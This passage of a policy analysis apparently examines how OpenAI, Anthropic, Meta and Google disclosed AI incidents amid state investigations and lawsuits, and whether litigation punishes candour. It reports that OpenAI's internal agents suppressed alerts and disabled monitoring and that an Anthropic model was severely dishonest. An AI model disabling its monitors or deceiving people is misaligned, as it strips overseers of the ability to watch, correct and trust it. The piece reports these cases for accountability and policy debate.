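OpenAI and Anthropic both kept making disclosures. OpenAI published its long technical report after 15 attorneys general had told it to preserve evidence and two days after Alabama opened its investigation. In early October, within days of California's subpoena, it reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This news was important and embarrassing because METR's collection of incidents from May had included no case of an agent effectively disabling a monitor. A month later, OpenAI published research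 that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Anthropic withdrew its July explanation in September, and in October it reported that its own model had been severely dishonest.

Bonta then cited OpenAI's October and November disclosures in the suit. Other developers will have noticed, but any effect on how openly they disclose incidents may not be visible for months.

The companies that had published the least also had the least to explain. By early December, Meta had still not published the retrospective it promised, and Google had kept quiet for weeks while states and regulators pursued OpenAI. Nobody outside those companies knows whether they held back because they feared lawsuits, but Meta had said just as little on August 5, before most of the inquiries began.

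So the objection seems weak for failures that are already public, where a company gains little from further silence and a false account could make things worse. It is more plausible for failures that outsiders haven't found. Arnold and Llerena also raise a fairness problem, which is that while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Dropping the investigations would remove that disadvantage, but also most of the consequences. A broad duty to report would be a better way to reduce it, because a company that stayed silent would be breaking the law.

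The cases also differ in what they penalise. LASST is suing over the break-in and using OpenAI's account to prove it, which does penalise candour. California is suing partly over OpenAI's assurances about safety, which Bonta calls deceptive, and complains that the company's lack of transparency has hidden the full extent of the problem. If the state wins on those grounds, other developers would have a reason to publish more and to promise only what they intend to do. If it wins mainly because OpenAI's own reports proved that the attack was foreseeable, lawyers for other developers will probably advise them to publish shorter reports.
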